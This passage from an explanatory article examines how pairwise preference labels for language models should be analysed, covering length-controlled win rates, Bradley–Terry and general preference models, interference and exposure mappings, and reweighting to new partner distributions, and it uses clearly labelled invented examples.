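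The model wins 54% of comparisons at equal length and 66% when its answer is longer, or 60% overall. Leaving aside the instruction term and the penalty on large coefficients, the regression attributes the gap between 54% and 66% to length and reports an adjusted win rate of 54%. How the model would really do with shorter answers depends on what else changes:

| What happens to the longer answers | Win rate |
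|---|---|
| They become shorter but keep their formatting | 60% |
| They become shorter, and only 20% are still formatted | 54% |
| All answers lose their formatting as well | 50% |

The adjusted win rate is correct for the middle row. It removes the effect of length and of the formatting that comes with it, but keeps the effect of formatting that the model uses at equal length. If the model's longer answers were also its better ones, the adjustment would remove the effect of quality too.

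Dubois and colleagues demonstrated an extreme case of this by cutting GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the adjusted rate was 25.9% because the regression attributed the losses to length. A penalty on large length coefficients reduced the adjusted rate to 12.2%. The adjusted rates' higher correlation with Chatbot Arena doesn't establish that the adjustment isolates quality, since voters there also respond to length.

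Dubois and colleagues note that the regression can include other features, as Arena's style control does. Each added feature removes one source of ambiguity, but unmeasured sources remain. The benchmark was still in use in 2025, when the conference version of *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reported its raw and adjusted win rates. GPT-4 Turbo, which serves as both baseline and judge, is now several generations old, so the method is of more lasting interest than the rankings.

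### Models that keep more than one number

A regression with a length term still gives each language model a single strength. Other models keep more information about the partner. Siththaranjan and colleagues make the smallest extension, giving each response a mean and a variance that reflects hidden context. The chance that one response beats another depends on the difference in means divided by the square root of the summed variances. A partner that divides raters therefore pulls the chance towards one half. This model can't represent a cycle, because the response with the higher mean is always more likely to win.

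Zhang and colleagues go further with a general preference model, which describes each response by a list of numbers. With two numbers per response, (v₁, v₂) for y and (v₁′, v₂′) for y′, the log-odds that y beats y′ are

v₁v₂′ − v₂v₁′.

If v₂ is 1 for every response, the log-odds reduce to v₁ − v₁′, which is the Bradley–Terry model. Cycles become possible when v₂ varies. For example, if A, B and C are equally spaced around a circle of radius 1, each beats the next with log-odds of 0.87, or 70% of the time, as in the cyclic example. Zhang and colleagues prove that a long enough list can reproduce any set of pairwise preferences.

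A pair classifier takes both responses as input together and predicts the label directly. It can also represent any pattern, but it has to run separately for every pair, and its prediction can depend on the order of the responses.

| Model | What it keeps about the partner | Can represent a cycle | Runs needed to compare 100 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | One score | No | 100 |
| Mean and variance | Two numbers | No | 100 |
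| General preference model | A list of numbers | Yes | 100 |
| Pair classifier | The whole text | Yes | At least 4,950 |

On four datasets that Zhang and colleagues built to contain cycles, their model predicted every preference correctly, while a Bradley–Terry model scored between 50.0% and 62.9%. Any ranking of three responses in a cycle gets at most two of the three pairs right, so 62.9% is close to the highest accuracy a single score can reach, although Zhang and colleagues liken the Bradley–Terry results to random guessing. Because the cycles were deliberate, these results don't show how common cycles are in ordinary labels.

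RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, is more informative about ordinary preferences. Zhang and colleagues trained general preference models and Bradley–Terry models on about 80,000 pairs. The best general preference model beat the Bradley–Terry model by 7.4 points when both were built on a 2-billion-parameter language model, but by only 1.3 points when both were built on an 8-billion-parameter one. The smaller gain may mean that a better single score captures most of what matters on this benchmark.

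They then used both kinds of model to train a language model and tested it on AlpacaEval. The general preference model led to a higher raw win rate and longer answers in all 12 comparisons, but a lower length-controlled win rate in ten. The general preference model may have learned to reward length or something that accompanies length, and the length-controlled win rate can't show which.

### What the richer models need from the data

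A Bradley–Terry model gives each response a single score, so it can predict how A will do against C from comparisons of A with B and B with C. Without that assumption, the developer has to compare A with C directly or find comparisons between similar responses. For 16 kinds of response, the Bradley–Terry model has 15 free scores, while an unrestricted model has 120 win probabilities to estimate, one for each pair. The general preference model lies in between. It represents each response with a list of numbers, and shorter lists need less data but rule out more patterns of preference. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) offers another compromise. It splits the log-odds into a ranking part and a cyclic part, and adds explicit constraints to make the two identifiable.

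Even unlimited pairs leave one question open. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepHalo*, model choices in which an option's value depends on the other options on display. They split that value into a base value, a term for each other option, and further terms for combinations of other options. In a pair there is only one other option, so the value of y is b(y) + c(y; y′), where c is the partner's influence. The log-odds that y beats y′ are then

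[b(y) − b(y′)] + [c(y; y′) − c(y′; y)].

The difference in b is the Bradley–Terry part, and the difference in c covers whatever a single score misses, but only their total can be estimated from pairwise labels. The log-odds fall by the same amount whether a formatted partner makes a cited source look less impressive or the source makes the formatting look more impressive, so the two effects can't be distinguished with any number of pairwise labels.

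Choices among three responses provide some of the missing information. If adding C to a display changes the odds between A and B, C has affected their values unequally. DeepHalo can represent such effects because each layer of its network adds interactions with one more option. To estimate them, a developer has to collect choices from larger displays and repeat those displays often enough to separate the third response's influence from ordinary inconsistency in the choices.

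Partner-dependent models also need a partner before they can score a response for training. Zhang and colleagues' general preference model averages a response's log-odds of being preferred over several answers from the language model being trained. In the cyclic example, A, B and C all average zero against an equal mix of the three, but A scores highest if the language model mostly produces B. The partner distribution still determines the ranking, but the developer can now change that distribution without collecting new labels, provided the original labels covered the relevant pairs.

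## Whether these averages can guide a choice between models

Developers usually estimate these averages to make a decision, such as whether to release a new version of a model. That decision may depend on a different number, even if the average is well defined and precisely estimated. Statisticians who study interference disagree about how serious this problem is. None of them discusses preference labels, so the applications to pairs below are again derivations.

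### The policing example

Auerbach and colleagues imagine a police department that randomly assigns extra officers to city blocks. The department wants to know how many crimes one more officer would prevent on a randomly chosen block. Interference matters because criminals may move to a block with fewer police, and a department that ignores this will count the displaced crimes as prevented.

In their model, the amount of crime on block i is

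α_i + β_i z_i + Σ γ_ir × (number of blocks at distance r from i with an extra officer),

where the sum runs over distances r. Here α_i is the crime with no extra officers anywhere, z_i is 1 if block i gets an officer and 0 otherwise, β_i is the effect of that officer, and γ_ir is the effect of an officer on a block at distance r. The effect of the policy is the average own-block effect plus the average total spillover. A department that knows which blocks affect which can estimate both parts from exposure effects and add them up.

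Suppose an officer prevents three crimes on the assigned block and 0.25 on each of four adjacent blocks, but adds 0.5 on each of eight blocks further out. The total change is −3 − 1 + 4 = 0, so the officer prevents no crime overall. A department that counts only adjacent blocks would estimate the spillover as −1 instead of +3, and conclude that the officer prevents four crimes.

Auerbach and colleagues show that a misspecified spillover effect is a weighted sum of the true spillovers, with weights that are never negative but need not sum to one. They also say the weights can be arbitrarily large, but this claim seems to rest on an error, because the formula in their preprint multiplies by the size of the wrong set of blocks. Under their own definition, the weight at each distance is the share of blocks at that distance that the department included, which lies between 0 and 1. A correct mapping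 gives every distance a weight of 1. The main objection still holds after this correction, since a weight of 1 on adjacent blocks and 0 on the others was enough to reverse the sign in the example above.

Misspecified effects can still have two uses. An estimate clearly different from zero is evidence against the hypothesis that there are no spillovers, and if all spillovers share a sign, the estimate reveals that sign. Neither use helps a developer much with response pairs. Forced choice already guarantees interference if raters have any preferences, and the result about signs requires independent treatments, but the features of a finished text are not independent.

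### Decisions that match the design

Sävje argues that researchers can define and estimate misspecified exposure effects without knowing the whole interference structure, but this does not resolve the policing objection. The guarantee about signs in his rejoinder does not resolve it either, because it concerns two exposures within the experiment and the department wants to know about crime across the whole city.

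Some decisions, however, match the experiment. In the invented example, the contrast of −0.07 between long and short partners is the right number for a developer choosing which part of the pool to use as benchmark opponents, even though it has the wrong sign as a measure of what raters think of length. A misspecified effect can therefore still be what a decision requires, although Auerbach and colleagues are right that exposure effects are not automatically useful.

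Leung (2024), in *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects Using Exposure Contrasts*, also distinguishes the causal meaning of a convex average of individual effects from its relevance to policy. He notes that, without interference, common policy effects are convex averages with specific weights. A developer therefore needs to know that the weights fit the decision, not only that they are non-negative.

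Park and Yang (2026), in *Decomposition of Spillover Effects Under Misspecification*, take a middle position. They start from the marginal policy effect, the change in the average outcome when the probability of treatment rises slightly. They then pick the outcome model with the smallest mean squared error among those that depend on treatments only through the researcher's exposure mapping. This model predicts the expected outcome given the exposure, which is the quantity Sävje uses. Its direct and spillover effects add up to its own marginal policy effect, as they do when the mapping is correct.

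Park and Yang prove that the error from a wrong mapping is at most a constant times the square root of the total outcome variance, summed over all units, that the exposure leaves unexplained. This guarantees that the mapping is informative about the true policy effect only when that total is small, which is a demanding condition. In the invented example, recording only the partner's length leaves a variance of 0.0064 per comparison. Over 1,000 comparisons that adds up to 6.4, whose square root is about 2.5, while a difference between two probabilities can't exceed 1. The actual error with isolated pairs would be far smaller, but the bound doesn't reflect this because it also has to cover cases in which every unit affects every other.

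They get a stronger result for programmes such as cash transfers, which can affect other people through local networks, as when recipients make gifts and loans, and through market prices. Under their assumptions, a researcher who models only one of these channels still recovers its spillover in a large sample, because one channel operates through a person's contacts and the other through the whole market. Length and formatting are not separated in this way, since both belong to the same text.

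### When even a correct mapping is not enough

Even with the right exposure mapping, a developer may not be able to use these averages to choose between models. In *Policy relevance of causal quantities in networks*, Loomba and Eckles (2026) distinguish two properties that researchers might want a quantity to have. It can summarise effects on individual units, and it can contain enough information to choose the best policy for assigning treatment. The average treatment effect has both properties when there is no interference, but many familiar quantities have only one when there is.

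In one of their examples, a person's outcome depends only on whether they have zero, one, or at least two treated neighbours, and the average outcome is highest with exactly one. The mapping is correct, but in many networks no assignment gives everyone exactly one treated neighbour. The averages also don't show who benefits. In one network from their paper, two people are each linked to the same three others. Suppose that outcomes in this network are zero except for some people with exactly one treated neighbour. The gains below are invented.

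| Who gains from exactly one treated neighbour | Average outcome at that exposure | Average outcome if each person has a 1/3 chance of treatment | Average outcome if each person has a 1/2 chance of treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two people with three neighbours, by 3 each | 1.2 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| The three people with two neighbours, by 2 each | 1.2 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

The averages by exposure are identical in the two rows, yet a treatment probability of 1/3 is better in the first and 1/2 is better in the second. A researcher who reported only those averages would have discarded the information needed to choose. Loomba and Eckles prove that averages by exposure determine the average outcome under a policy only if the policy gives every unit the same chance of each exposure. Otherwise the averages give only a range for that outcome, which can be wide. A correct mapping was sufficient in the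 policing example, but Loomba and Eckles point out that this depended on other features of the example.

A more detailed mapping doesn't necessarily help. If everyone receives the treatment, the share of treated neighbours is 100% for everyone, but the number is higher for people with more neighbours. Exposure that is uniform under a mapping that records the share can therefore vary under one that records the number.

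Loomba and Eckles recommend a simpler quantity, the expected average outcome. For a policy π that assigns treatments Z at random to n units, it is

EAO(π) = E_π[(1/n) Σ y_i(Z)].

This is the average outcome of all units under each possible assignment, averaged again over the assignments that the policy could produce. It doesn't use an exposure mapping. Every unit counts in every assignment, so the two averages can be taken in either order. The difference between two policies therefore equals the average change in each unit's expected outcome, and it has both properties as long as the decision maker cares about the average outcome. Loomba and Eckles still consider averages by exposure useful for basic research on how people respond to one another.

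### Forced choice holds the average at one half

The expected average outcome is useless for choosing between models if it is applied literally to response pairs, because forced choice fixes it at one half. If a developer added a factual error to every response, the average would still be one half.

Park and Yang's marginal policy effect is zero for the same reason. In the earlier example with two copies of a response, adding a source to one copy raises its chance of being preferred by 0.12 and lowers the other's by 0.12, so the direct effect and the spillover cancel.

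If the developer fixes a reference set of partners and counts only the candidate model's responses as units, the expected average outcome is the candidate's win rate against those partners, averaged over prompts. The developer can then compare two candidates by running both against the same set, without having to decide which features of the partners matter.

Comparing the two candidates directly also means choosing a reference set, in which each candidate's only opponent is the other. This can favor a different candidate than average win rates do. In the earlier example with responses D, E and F, D beats E head to head but E has the higher average win rate, so the better choice between them depends on which opponents they will face.

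Alternatively, the developer can change the outcome by having raters score each response alone on a fixed scale. The average can then rise or fall when every response changes. This is closer to ordinary use, where a person sees only one answer. However, judges often give two different responses the same whole-number score, which can hide small improvements.

### A choice that reverses with the partners

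Suppose a new version of a model opens each answer with a short summary. This raises its chance of winning by 0.10 against plain partners and lowers it by 0.06 against formatted ones. If a share q of partners are formatted, the average effect is

0.10(1 − q) − 0.06q = 0.10 − 0.16q.

| Share of partners that are formatted | Average effect of the summary |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.068 |
| 50% | 0.020 |
| 62.5% | 0 |
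| 90% | −0.044 |

A developer who tests the summary against a pool in which half of the responses are formatted will adopt it. But if 90% of the responses it later competes with are formatted, the developer should have left it out. Both averages are correct, and each would support a sound decision about its own pool.

The problem that Loomba and Eckles describe can arise here too. Suppose "partner is formatted" is a correct mapping for every prompt, and half of the prompts ask for code and half are small talk.

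| Type of prompt | Share of partners that are formatted | Effect against plain partners | Effect against formatted partners | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 80% | 0.16 | −0.12 | −0.064 |
| Small talk | 20% | 0.04 | 0 | 0.032 |

Averaged over the two types of prompt, the effect is still 0.10 against plain partners and −0.06 against formatted ones, and half of all partners are still formatted. The formula gives 0.02 from these figures, but the true average is −0.016. If the effects for code and small talk were swapped, the formula would still give 0.02, but the true average would be 0.056. The developer therefore has to combine effects and partner shares within each type of prompt before averaging.

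### Reweighting to a new partner distribution

A developer who has labels from one pool but must make a decision about another can sometimes do so without collecting new labels. Researchers who run conjoint experiments face a similar problem, because the average marginal component effect depends on the distribution from which they draw the other attributes. Fu and Li cite de la Cuesta, Egami and Imai (2022) on the external validity of conjoint experiments, meaning how far the results hold outside the experiment.

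For response pairs, the calculation takes the effect measured against each recorded kind of partner and averages these effects using the shares in the target pool. Equivalently, the analyst can weight each comparison by

(share of this kind of partner in the target pool) / (share of this kind of partner in the data).

If half of the partners in the data are formatted and 90% of those in the new pool are, comparisons with formatted partners get a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and the others get 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The reweighted effect of the summary is 0.9 × (−0.06) + 0.1 × 0.10 = −0.044, which is correct for the new pool.

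Reweighting reduces precision, because a few comparisons may receive most of the weight. With these weights, 1,000 comparisons give about as much precision as 610 unweighted ones. If only 10% of the partners in the data were formatted, they would give about as much as 123. If none were, no weighting could make up for the missing comparisons.

The method also needs a record of the feature whose frequency changes. Suppose the analyst recorded only length in the pool from the invented example, where 80% of long partners and 20% of short ones are formatted. The summary's measured effect is then −0.028 against long partners and 0.068 against short ones. Consider two target pools:

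| Target pool | Estimate after reweighting by length | True effect |
|---|---|---|
| 90% long, with formatting as common at each length as before | −0.018 | −0.018 |
| 50% long, with 90% of partners formatted at each length | 0.020 | −0.044 |

Reweighting works in the first pool even though the mapping is misspecified and length has no influence on the summary's effect. Long partners in the new pool have the same mix of formatting as long partners in the old one, so the measured effects still apply. In the second pool, only formatting has changed. The share of long partners is the same, so every weight is 1 and the estimate stays at 0.020. The weights can't account for the change because the analyst didn't record formatting.

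The summary's effect differs by 0.16 between plain and formatted partners, so the 0.020 keeps its sign as long as formatting becomes less than 12.5 percentage points more common, on average, among partners of the same length. A developer who never recorded formatting can't calculate this threshold, because they won't have an estimate of the 0.16.

If the developer kept the full text of every response, they can easily repair the omission by using a script to count the headings. People can also label tone and accuracy afterwards, though this takes more work. The stored pairs don't record changes in how the site displays responses or in the earlier conversation a voter has just read, so studying these influences requires new comparisons in the new setting. With win rates near one half, about 2,000 comparisons for each version of the model would be enough to detect an effect of −0.044 with 80%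 probability, but detecting an effect of 0.02 would take about 9,800.
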